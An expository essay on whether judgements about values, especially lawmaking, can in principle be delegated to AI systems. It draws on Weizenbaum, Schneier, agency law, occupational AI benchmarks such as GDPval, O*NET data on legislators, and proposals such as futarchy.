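# Whether Judgement About Values Can Be Delegated to AI Systems

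## The question and what "in principle" means

Delegating a judgement about values to an AI system means letting the system decide what is good, right or more important, and letting its decision stand without a person judging the matter again. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether people may do this. Lawmaking is perhaps the hardest case, because a law also binds those who voted against it.

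The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in a short essay, *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, that such judgements belong to people. He divides decisions into fact-based and judgement-based ones. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and a patient would want a machine to answer it if the machine were demonstrably better than a doctor. He uses chess to show how such work passes from people to machines. People were best until the 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat the best human player. For a while a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins on its own. He holds that immigration policy is different because it has no single right answer and depends on what a society values. He says the same of a dispute between one neighbour's right to play music and another's right to quiet. Machines might apply the rules once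 people have worked them out, and send the hard cases back to people. But he writes that the fundamental value judgements "will likely remain our domain".

"Likely" makes this a forecast, which someone could accept or reject whether or not they object to machines taking over. The essay also gives two reasons that support different conclusions. One is that value questions have no factual answer. If so, neither a machine nor a person can be better at them than anyone else, and that alone does not settle who should decide. The other is that justice is "inherently a human quality", which is closer to a reason for keeping machines out, though Schneier does not spell it out. Keith Douglas, the first reader to comment under the essay, asked whether the line was supposed to be that people are better at these questions or that the questions are so hard that caution is in order. If people are merely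 better, he asked, what happens when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical or political matter? People once thought that grandmaster chess was safely human too.

Some of the public may already believe such a claim. Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota cite three rounds of surveys that the Collective Intelligence Project ran between March and August 2025, in which people consistently believed that AI chatbots could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The finding may reflect a low opinion of representatives as much as a high opinion of chatbots, and people can think that someone would decide better without agreeing to obey them.

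### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

Schneier's claim has an older and stronger version. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing a patient's typed sentences as questions. He thought of it mainly as a parody. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) recounts in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Weizenbaum was alarmed when users confided in the program and when medical journals looked forward to clinics treating hundreds of patients at once with improved versions.

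The lesson Weizenbaum drew in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) does not depend on what computers can do. In a passage that David Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some may even be correct. But he argues that "they ought not be given such tasks", because they would always reach their decisions on bases that no human being should be willing to accept. Just Tech's summary of the book describes the underlying distinction as one between deciding, which is computation and can ultimately be programmed, and choosing, which comes from judgement.

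John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the book and took Weizenbaum to be claiming that nobody could make computers reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having claimed this. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. His claim was that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs, because it learns from a different experience of the world. But he confirmed that it was "genuinely a main point of the book" that there are tasks computers should not do. McCarthy saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patients lost in return. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

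Weizenbaum's reasons for drawing the line in particular places have held up less well than the idea that there is a line. Stephen Downes, who finds this part of the argument weak, identifies two criteria. People should reject projects that a civilised person ought to be disgusted even to contemplate, and projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Weizenbaum's example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which is now an ordinary feature of telephones. A rule that would have ruled out dictation software is not much help in deciding whether machines should do the work of parliaments. The lasting question, which Tasioulas names after Weizenbaum, is whether there are objectives that people cannot properly assign to machines, whatever the machines can do.

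### Value judgement, advice, deference, delegation

A family decision shows how these four terms differ. A man's father has lost his memory and can no longer manage alone. The father could move to a care home, where he would be safe, or stay in his own house with some help, where he would be happier but might fall. How likely he is to fall is a question of fact, which concerns what is the case or what will happen. Deciding whether his safety matters more than his staying at home is a value judgement, which concerns what is good, right or more important.

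The son asks a friend who has nursed old people for thirty years, and she recommends the care home. If he considers what she says and is free to reject it, he has taken advice. If he goes further and comes to believe that the care home is right because she believes it, without seeing the reasons for himself, he has deferred to her. The decision is still his to make, and he could still change his mind. He delegates the decision if he gives his sister the power to make it. If she then chooses the house, the father stays there even if the son thinks she is wrong.

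Deference is therefore about what a person believes, while delegation is about who holds the power to decide, and either can occur without the other. A minister might defer to an adviser on every question without delegating any decision. In practice, the difference between advice and delegation can be small. Tasioulas points to automation bias, the tendency of human decision-makers to go along with an AI system even when the final decision is formally theirs. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has effectively delegated the decision to it.

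Delegation also comes in weaker and stronger forms. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a standard summary of American law on acting for others, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and remains subject to the principal's control. The principal can ordinarily revoke the agent's authority even after agreeing not to. The son might give his sister power on those terms, or he might give it permanently, which is a much stronger form of delegation.

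### Three meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says that people cannot delegate value judgements to an AI may mean that the result would not count as their judgement. A promise is the simplest case. If a woman's brother swears to her fiancé that she will be faithful, she has made no vow, even if he knows her well and turns out to be right. The law treats some acts similarly. The American Law Institute holds that when an act is not delegable, an agent's performance of it does not constitute performance by the principal. *Third-Party Rights*, a textbook chapter on contract, gives the example of an opera association that hires a famous singer for *Carmen*, only for her to send her understudy. The singer is in breach of contract even if the understudy sings beautifully.

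Dorfman and Harel (2024) apply this kind of objection to government in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*. They argue that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions, meaning decisions made in the name of the public, and that this bears on whether such algorithms can legitimately replace public officials. Any argument of this type faces the difficulty that what an act counts as often depends on rules that people can change. For example, an agent with authority can bind another person to a contract, which is a sort of promise. If a vote in parliament must come from a person only because of convention, a new convention could let a machine's vote count. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to identify something underlying the convention that would not change with it.

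Someone who says that a decision cannot in principle be delegated may instead mean that the decision would be valid but that delegating it would wrong somebody. If a state let a machine sentence a prisoner, the sentence would be valid and he would go to prison, but he would complain that he was entitled to be sentenced by a person. Weizenbaum's "ought not" is an objection of this kind, and so is the right to a human decision, for which Tasioulas explores the moral case. He thinks such a right could impose three sorts of duties on others: to let people opt out of an automated procedure, to let them appeal from it to a human being, and, in some matters, not to subject them to an automated decision at all, even if they would prefer one.

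Or the speaker may mean only that delegation would be unwise for now. Weizenbaum's famous passage ends with this much milder claim. "Since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", he wrote, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Finding a way to make computers wise would completely answer that objection, but it would not answer his claim, a few lines earlier, that computers decide "always and necessarily" on unacceptable bases. Weizenbaum seems to have held both views, and readers who quote him do not always notice which one they are quoting.

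An objection in principle is one that would still hold if the AI were accurate, honest, secure and well-meaning. "It would not count" and "it would wrong somebody even if it went well" are objections of this kind. "It would be unwise for now" is an objection in practice, because it rests on a defect that better technology or institutions could remove. An objection in practice could still be reason enough to refuse for the next fifty years.

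### The ideal AI as a test

People usually raise the two sorts of objection together, so they are easy to confuse. One way to separate them is to imagine an ideal AI, one without any technical defect, and see which objections still apply. Philosophers already argue like this. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, grant that a machine might one day make moral decisions just as good as a human's, but hold that deploying it in war would still be impermissible because it could not act for the right reasons. (*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes their argument.) *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues similarly about public administration, warning that the problems it identifies are likely to persist even after technology has overcome bias and opacity.

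The objection that an AI makes mistakes does not apply to the ideal AI, which makes none. Even for real systems, the objection depends on how their mistakes compare with those of people. Tasioulas cites a finding from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that one judge in the United States asylum system admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Tasioulas notes that some variation among judges may not be error, because more than one answer can be acceptable when several values are in play. A gap that wide is hard to explain in this way. Anyone who objects to machines only because they make mistakes should drop the objection once machines make fewer than the judges do.

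Now take the objection that an AI is not one of us. Making the system more accurate does nothing to meet it. The ideal AI still will not live under the laws it makes or grow old on the pension it sets. Tasioulas gives the thought a more exact form for the courts. Being judged by a fellow human being who can answer for the decision is, he suggests, part of being respected as a rational agent. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm even knowing that the human might make more errors. (Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm.)

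An objection can apply even to an ideal AI and still be a bad one. People have also preferred judges of their own race, and nobody should count that in favour of such judges. The offenders' preference shows that the objection is sincere, but its defenders still have to explain why belonging to the same group should matter here when it should not in the case of race. Tasioulas offers answerability and a kind of solidarity between rational beings as the reason, and leaves open how far these could justify accepting worse decisions.

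The test has some difficulties. If value questions have no right answers, as Schneier believes, it is unclear what "accurate" could mean. It is safest to stipulate that if anything makes one value judgement better than another, the ideal AI judges accordingly, and that if nothing does, it is accurate only about the facts. The ideal AI also cannot be neutral. Schneier remarked in an interview on *Keen On America* (2025) that "A value is just a bias we like", and a system that ranks safety above independence does lean one way. Engineers cannot remove every leaning from a machine that is supposed to rank things, and choosing which to remove is itself a value judgement. Weizenbaum's objection that machine intelligence is alien raises a further difficulty. If better training could remove this alienness, it is a technical defect and the ideal AI lacks it, but Weizenbaum thought it was necessary.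 The test cannot be applied to his objection until that disagreement is settled.

### The legislator's work

A legislator drafts bills, bargains over them with colleagues, answers to voters, and votes. AI is already used for drafting. Schneier's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* dates the first enacted law written by AI to 2023, when a municipal legislator in Brazil passed it. A machine that drafts is giving advice, as long as people read the text and remain free to amend or reject it. Delegating the bargaining is less comfortable, because each concession gives up some of one good for some of another, and a system with authority to close the deal makes that trade on someone's behalf. Answering to voters means giving them reasons and risking one's seat. An ideal AI could presumably give excellent reasons, but it is much less clear what losing the seat would mean for it. The vote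 turns a text into a rule others must obey, so a people that gave a machine the deciding vote would have delegated lawmaking even if humans still wrote every word of the bills.

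## Occupations judged by results and occupations judged by values

Schneier contrasts chess with immigration policy, assuming that people can tell when someone has played chess well but cannot tell in the same way when someone has made good policy. Skill at chess is an example of measurable competence, which requires a standard of success that meets three conditions. The standard has to be independent of the worker's own opinion, or workers would be marking their own work. People have to be able to observe whether the worker met it. And everyone with a stake in the result has to accept the standard before they know the result, because afterwards each could pick whichever standard suited them.

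Chess meets all of these conditions. The rules define a win, anyone can see the final position, and both players accepted the rules before playing, so the result stands even if the loser thinks he deserved to win.

Radiology is the first case in which results can be hard to observe. A radiologist who says that a shadow on a scan is cancer will usually find out whether she was right, because a surgeon takes a sample and a pathologist examines it. If she says that the shadow is harmless, she may never find out. The patient goes home, and if cancer appears three years later, it can be hard to tell whether it was there at the time of the scan. Hospitals can solve much of this problem by following large groups of patients for years, so there is a standard for judging readings, but it is slow and incomplete. Patients and doctors still agree about what a correct reading would be.

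People agree less about what counts as success for a central banker. If a government tells its central bank to keep inflation at 2 per cent, anyone can check the result in the monthly statistics without relying on the banker's opinion of his own work. It is harder to tell how much of the result is his doing, since oil prices also move inflation. But the US Congress gave the Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment and stable prices without saying how much unemployment to accept in order to lower inflation by a percentage point. When the goals conflict, two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether the Federal Reserve did well.

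A judge's rulings are public, and litigants know in advance that the court will decide, but there is no independent check on whether she ruled correctly. Nothing outside the law's own reasoning shows, for example, that four years was the right sentence. The usual check is an appeal, which is decided by more senior judges who reason in the same way. The highest court's rulings cannot be appealed, and Justice Robert Jackson observed in 1953 that the US Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final.

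A legislator's work, or at least the most important part of it, fails every condition. People can observe some effects of a law, such as how much money a tax raises. But whether the law was a success depends on how much weight one gives to the money, to fairness and to being left alone, and voters elect legislators partly for their opinions on how to weigh these. Political parties also don't agree beforehand on what would count as success, and that disagreement is a large part of why there are different parties.

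Re-election measures whether legislators can win votes, but not whether their laws are good. The result does not depend on their own opinion, everybody can see the count, and candidates accept the rules in advance. But the losers agree only that the winner will hold the seat, and they usually go on saying that her laws were bad. A machine that learned to maximise votes would become competent at winning elections, which is a different skill from making good laws and perhaps not one that people would want it to have.

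### Why AI systems need a standard

Developers train current AI systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This works best where scoring is easy and reliable, as in chess, mathematics problems with known answers, and computer code that has to pass tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, also needs a standard for scoring answers.

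Where there is no such standard, developers can ask people, or other AI systems, which of two answers is better. The system then learns to produce what those raters prefer. That may be good enough for the minutes of a meeting. For a law on abortion, the score would depend on who the raters were, and a score of 95 per cent would mean only that the system agrees with them.

There is reason to expect AI to improve faster at work whose results can be checked than at work judged by values, and to expect its developers to be able to prove that improvement. This doesn't show that AI must be bad at work judged by values. A person can have good judgement without being able to demonstrate it to someone who disagrees, and presumably a machine could too. But the lack of a demonstration matters more when a decision binds people who disagree with it than when an adviser gives private advice.

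### How occupational tests choose and grade jobs

The best-known test of AI on ordinary professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which chose occupations by their economic size. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector it looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of an occupation's tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo.

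The occupations under "Government" are compliance officers, administrative services managers, social workers for children, families and schools, supervisors of police and detectives, and recreation workers. Legislators are not among the 44 occupations. When Patwardhan and colleagues report that the strongest models of 2025 approached parity with human experts in government, they mean experts in these five occupations.

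The selection method has no criterion for whether an occupation involves values, so the omission of legislators does not reflect a view about values. There are probably too few legislators to qualify. Recreation workers earn $11.5 billion a year in total, the least of the five groups. Congress and the fifty state legislatures have fewer than 8,000 members, who would have to earn about $1.4 million each to match that. Local councillors are far more numerous, but most earn little. Legislators may also do too much of their work in person to pass the digital test.

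The grading is more relevant here. Experts from the occupation read a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work done for it, some by people and some by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts rated 47.6 per cent of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, as good as or better than the human expert's. Two experts grading the same work agreed 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random grading.

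GDPval therefore judges work by the opinion of other professionals. Their opinion is independent of whoever did the work, and it is a usable standard because accountants, for example, mostly want the same things from a set of accounts. An automated grader is less independent. OpenAI's grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time overall, but less often when it graded OpenAI's own more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to rate their own answers more highly.

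One could build a similar test for legislation by asking former legislators to rank draft bills without knowing who wrote them. They might well agree as often as the accountants do on whether a bill is clear and matches its sponsor's intent. Their agreement on whether it should pass would depend on their parties. Two members of the same party would usually agree, while two from opposing parties might agree less often than chance. The organisers could make the test appear more reliable by recruiting all the graders from one party, which suggests that it would no longer be measuring competence.

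GDPval also gives the worker an aim. Graders rated 89 per cent of the tasks as well specified. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. The test also excludes communication between individuals. Legislators often have to decide whether there is a problem for government to solve and then bargain with colleagues about it, so a GDPval task for legislators would mostly have to begin after they had done both.

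Later tests have not closed this gap. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) adds 83 tasks, called GDPWorks, covering 36 occupations that GDPval lacked, such as bioinformatics scientists, environmental scientists and purchasing managers. By the paper's figures, these tasks take experts a median of 4 hours, against 2.34 for GDPval's. The paper's main results use the older GDPval tasks, with an AI model as judge. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or about 72 per cent. This is close to the rate at which GDPval's human experts agreed with one another, although the two papers calculate agreement differently.

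Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject choosing occupations by share of GDP or from official lists. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields, so they test those, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and deliberately leave out government. The best model scores only 12 per cent, and nearly every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks. These low scores give little support to sceptics about machine legislators, because the tasks were chosen for being hard. Higher scores next year would be just as little help in deciding whether a machine should vote on a budget.

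### Legislators in labour statistics

Official statistics do count legislators, but they give little detail about the work. GDPval and much other research on AI and jobs depend on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Legislators* profile covers elected officials who develop, introduce or enact laws. The profile lists thirty tasks, which analysts last updated in 2006, according to O*NET's record of changes. For most occupations, O*NET also rates the abilities required, such as memory or deductive reasoning. It has no such ratings for legislators, and according to a note at the top of the profile, there are "currently no plans" to fill in the missing parts.

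The profile gives a median salary of $108,510 and employment of 3.9 million, but both figures are for top executives in general. Its ratings of work styles date from 2025 and have "AI/Expert" as their source, so an AI system apparently helped judge what sort of character a lawmaker needs. Legislators are rated 100 for leadership, 98 for integrity, 59 for empathy and 33 for cautiousness.

These gaps matter because researchers use O*NET to estimate how far AI could do or assist with each job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* of August 2026 combine five such estimates and sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Felten, Raj and Seamans produced one of the five by asking survey respondents whether ten applications of AI are related to the abilities listed in O*NET. Their method cannot score an occupation that has no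 ability ratings. Where a source has no score for an occupation, the Bureau predicts one from the other sources and from the occupation's broad group. It did this for 211 of 4,155 scores, affecting 75 occupations. Legislators belong to the management group, so the Bureau would predict any missing score for them partly from data on managers.

Two of the other estimates are based on whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. That test is sensible for drafting an amendment but makes little sense for a vote, which takes seconds and whose importance doesn't depend on how long it takes. The Bureau warns that all five sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks and ignore bottlenecks. In a legislature the vote is the bottleneck, because even if machines did everything else in a tenth of the time, no bill would become law until enough members voted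 for it.

GDPval faced the same shortage of data. It normally weights an occupation's tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, but O*NET has no such ratings for legislators or some thirty other occupations. For these, it weights each task by how often it appears in the database. Every task on the legislators' list appears once, so voting on a bill counts as much as overseeing an expense allowance or speaking to students. These equal weights may do no harm in deciding whether a job is mostly digital, but they are not a sound basis for deciding how much of a legislator's work a machine could take over.

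### Where being human is part of the service

In some work, a perfect result is not enough because people want or require a human to produce it. Chess is an example, though its results can also be measured. Unlike the patient in Schneier's tumour example, chess spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure, so they still pay to watch grandmasters even though programs play better.

AI forecasters have had to account for this kind of work. A 2016 survey associated with the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that an earlier survey had asked only about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. But the 2016 survey also told respondents,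 in wording that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces, to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

Even a very demanding forecast of machine ability therefore doesn't imply that machines will replace jurors. It is unclear whether it implies that they will replace legislators, since being accepted as a representative might be an advantage of the same sort. A researcher who predicted high-level machine intelligence by 2060 may or may not have meant that machines would be fit to serve in parliament by then.

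The example of the juror also shows that work can require a human being without being mainly about values. A criminal jury's central question is often whether the defendant committed the crime, which is a question of fact even if nobody can ever check the answer. If a legal system requires human jurors, the reason can't be only that machines are unable to determine such facts. So showing that lawmaking depends on values would not by itself show that lawmakers must be human, and someone could hold that they must be human for a different reason.

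People may insist on a human for different reasons. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which analyses 921 occupations, observes that people may remain essential where customers want human interaction or where institutions require human accountability. Customers' wants are a matter of taste, and if chess fans lost interest in human players, the players could complain only about their lost income. But when a rule requires human accountability, the people it protects may believe they have a right to it, as a defendant might over a jury trial, even if most people no longer cared whether jurors were human.

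### Questions and jobs

The thirty tasks that O*NET lists for legislators are of mixed kinds. One is to conduct "head counts" to predict the outcome of a vote. This meets every condition of measurable competence, because the vote takes place and the prediction turns out right or wrong. Making sure that the expense accounts balance at the end of the year also meets them. Analysing the implications of a proposed law is mostly forecasting, although the results can take years to arrive and people will dispute what caused them. Other tasks are plainly value judgements, such as deciding whether government needs to act, or making decisions that balance the views of citizens, officials and party leaders.

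The occupations in GDPval are also mixed. A social worker may have to say whether a child is better off with a neglectful mother or with strangers, and an editor decides whether a story is worth the distress it will cause. Even a radiologist has to decide how many healthy people it is worth frightening to catch one more cancer, and much technical work involves similar value choices.

The distinction therefore applies better to questions than to jobs. Schneier's original claim was about decisions, and it still largely holds. But someone's job title doesn't tell us whether a machine could do the job. AI might be able to do 80 per cent of a legislator's work, but that wouldn't settle who should cast the vote. The fact that legislation is about values is also no reason to keep machines from doing head counts.

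Legislation still seems to differ from radiology in how central value judgements are to the job. If a health authority decides how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found, the radiologist loses a value judgement but keeps nearly all of her job. If machines take over the checkable parts of a legislator's work, such as drafting, forecasting and head counts, the legislator still has to decide which bills should become law, which is the purpose of the office.

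The best argument for calling legislation a value occupation is that legislators set many of the standards used to judge other occupations. In a democracy, the legislature does much of the work of setting the central banker's target, the judge's range of sentences and the radiologist's legal duty of care. Legislators could check their own decisions against a standard only if somebody had set one for them. Constitutions do part of this by forbidding certain laws. But a constitution that settled every trade-off in advance would itself be the legislation, and the people who wrote it would have had no agreed measure of success. Some person or body has to choose the standard, and appealing to that standard can't show someone who rejects it that the choice was good.

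However, much lawmaking is less divisive than the argument suggests. A rough test is whether members of a parliament would still vote differently if they all agreed about exactly what a bill would do. They probably wouldn't on a bill about bridge inspections, since almost everyone wants bridges to stay up. Some disputes that seem to be about values would also disappear, since many opponents of a higher minimum wage oppose it because they expect it to reduce employment. But members might still divide over an inheritance tax even if they agreed on how much it would raise and how many family farms it would break up. Nobody knows what share of votes would remain divided in this way. If the share is small, a machine with measurable skill at forecasting could settle much of what parliaments now argue about, but the remaining votes would probably include many of those that people care about most.

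## Whether people can set the aims and leave the means to AI

If much of what parliaments argue about is forecasting, people could perhaps split the work of lawmaking with AI. Citizens would decide what they want laws to achieve, and an AI system would find the laws most likely to achieve it. The system would make no value judgements, and voters could govern themselves without learning economics. Versions of this proposal from before today's AI give the system's role to human experts or markets. All versions depend on people being able to state their aims so fully that only questions of fact remain.

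### Citizens as choosers of aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed such a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose the aims of society, while legislators, officials and experts find the means. He relieves citizens of finding the means because it takes a great deal of social science, which most people cannot learn while doing their own jobs. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), he accepts that some people think better about aims than others. He still leaves the aims to all citizens because, he argues, nobody can identify the better thinkers in a way that a society with many different outlooks would accept.

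Citizens must set aims detailed enough to guide policy, choosing values, including rights, and the trade-offs between them. "Safer roads" would be too vague, because it leaves open how much slower people are willing to travel. Christiano's legislators therefore do less weighing of values than real legislators do, so replacing them with a machine would take less away from people than replacing a real parliament would.

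Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, argues that even the least powerful citizens probably gain power by leaving the choice of means to others, because a public that tried to decide everything directly would decide so badly that it controlled very little. He admits that this division of labour also threatens equality, since some people end up with more power than others. If the means were left to an AI system, the people with more power might be those who run it.

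Citizens also need to know that whoever finds the means is pursuing the citizens' aims. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes four mechanisms that Christiano relies on. Citizens can trust experts who share their background and outlook, and people who understand part of an expert's field can check some of the reasoning. Experts from rival parties look for one another's mistakes, and experts who prove incompetent or disloyal lose their positions. Some of this would carry over to AI, since rival parties could run rival systems and specialists could check parts of the output. But an AI system shares no background with voters, and the threat of losing its position may not influence it, although it would influence its developer.

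The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that voters could check even human experts. In *Values-Only Voting* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares voters to a yacht owner who leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But suppose voters elect a party whose only aim is to reduce unemployment, and unemployment doubles in four years. The party may have failed, or it may have prevented something worse. To find out which, voters would need the knowledge that leaving the means to experts was supposed to make unnecessary.

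A forecasting machine would partly help with this. Prijić-Samaržija argues that citizens need not follow an expert's reasoning if they have evidence that the procedure is reliable, and a public record of thousands of the machine's earlier forecasts could provide that evidence. But the record would cover only the policies that governments adopted. Nobody observes what unemployment would have been under the alternatives, except where a government tries different policies in similar places.

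Brennan's objection is practical, because an ideal AI would pursue the aims it was given and the only remaining problem would be knowing that one had such an AI. Christiano thinks this knowledge matters in itself. He regards citizens' control as seriously incomplete if they set the aims but have no idea whether anyone is pursuing them.

### Betting on the means

The economist Robin Hanson would replace the experts with betting markets. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes democracy as a way of combining both people's values and their information. He thinks it combines information badly, so he would reform that part and leave how it combines values unchanged. In *Futarchy*, he calls the resulting form of government futarchy, and his slogan for it is to vote on values but bet on beliefs.

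Elected representatives first define a measure of national welfare, which might start from gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality and the state of the environment. When someone proposes a policy, two markets open. Traders in one bet on what the measure will be some years later if the policy becomes law, and traders in the other bet on what it will be if the policy does not. Once the decision is known, the organisers cancel the bets whose condition was not met and return the stakes. Each price is therefore an estimate of national welfare under one of the two outcomes. Suppose traders expect the measure to stand at 104 with the policy and 101 without it. The policy becomes law, because under Hanson's basic rule a proposal passes when the market estimate of welfare is clearly higher with it than without it. Years later, officials calculate the actual figure and the winners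 collect.

Hanson trusts markets because people who know little lose money and stop betting, while anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. He reports that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. A law's effect on a whole country is harder to predict than printer sales. People could also mistake what happens when a policy passes for what the policy causes. If a government tends to pass a policy when it privately expects a boom, welfare will be higher in the cases where the policy passes, even if the policy has no effect. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding at random whether to pass some policies. Better forecasters would also help, and the scheme would allow AI systems to trade.

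The formula for welfare has to contain all the value judgements. Hanson intends futarchy to be neutral between ideologies, so it could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want. But it gives no weight to anything the formula omits. Under the basic rule, a law that abolished jury trials and slightly raised measured welfare would pass, unless the representatives had thought to include juries in the formula.

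### The objective that officials must set

Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017) applies a similar division to American government agencies that use machine learning. Their simplest example is the traffic signal system in Los Angeles. A red light is a rule for everyone who wants to drive through a junction at that moment, and by their account no official chooses when the light turns red or can really explain why it does. They doubt that prediction alone could produce more complicated rules, because somebody has to choose whom to regulate, what to require of them and what happens if they disobey.

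They suggest how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, might automate more of this work:

1. Programmers write several possible regulations, including the option of having none.
2. They build a simulation of the employers, in which each simulated employer learns how to respond to a regulation so as to make the most profit.
3. The simulation runs each regulation in turn and records the effects.
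4. A program selects the regulation whose effects score highest on an objective function, a formula that turns results into a single score.

Learning algorithms "do not set their own objective functions", as Coglianese and Lehr put it. Officials choose those functions and also supply the data and the constraints. A practical objection is that the data would often be inadequate, because nobody has records of a world in which the new rule already applies. Simulated data can fill the gap where people understand the process well, as with infections spreading through a hospital, but much less reliably for complex financial products.

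Coglianese and Lehr find the need for an objective reassuring because an exact formula gives an agency clearer instructions than a phrase such as "the public interest", which American courts have accepted as a sufficient guide when Congress delegates power. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, published in The Regulatory Review, they add that the formula's basic terms would always be open to disclosure. The law professor Bernard Bell is more worried because he thinks AI has adverse implications for the principles that regulations should rationally connect means to ends and be open to review by outsiders.

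The claim that people must set the objective also described the learning systems of 2017. An official can now get a language model to propose the formula, including the weights. Technology therefore no longer guarantees that people choose the aims, and a government that wanted them to would have to require it.

### A lower speed limit

In a hypothetical example, a government is considering a lower speed limit, and an AI system forecasts that each year it would prevent 4 deaths and add 2 million hours to people's journeys. At 10 euros an hour, the delay costs 20 million euros a year, or 5 million for each death prevented. The limit is therefore worth adopting only if preventing a death is worth more than 5 million euros.

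The 4 deaths and the 2 million hours are forecasts, which the government could check roughly by trying the limit on some roads and not on others. The 5 million is arithmetic, but whether preventing a death is worth more than that is a value judgement that no trial would settle. Economists can estimate what people pay for slightly safer cars, but the government would still have to decide whether to use that figure. The 10 euros also depends on a value judgement. Surveys might show that rich drivers would pay 30 euros to save an hour and poor drivers 5, and someone would have to decide whether a rich driver's hour should count for more.

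Good forecasts are still valuable. If the limit is forecast to prevent 4 deaths, a government that values preventing a death at 6 million euros should adopt it, because it gains 24 million for a cost of 20 million. If the limit would actually prevent only 3 deaths, the gain is 18 million and the government should not adopt it. A more accurate forecaster would save this government from a mistake by its own standards, but would not change the decision of a government that valued preventing a death at 10 million, which should adopt the limit in either case.

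So far the example leaves out who bears the delay and who is saved. If the 2 million hours fall on 100,000 commuters, each loses 20 hours a year, or about five minutes every working day. If 10 million drivers share the delay, each loses 12 minutes a year and will hardly notice. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, though many people would not consider them equal. The people saved might be speeding drivers or children walking to school. A voter who had settled on 5 million euros before learning these details could reasonably want to reconsider.

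Full instructions to the machine would have to cover all of these possibilities, and legislatures do not write instructions like that. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which sets general goals such as less pollution and better public health. The Environmental Protection Agency then has to decide how much economic harm to accept in return. A machine that took over the agency's work under the present law would also take over that value judgement.

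### How sure is sure enough

Even if people set all the aims, the rest of the work might not be purely factual. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements just by accepting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

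The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let whoever has to act decide what to do.

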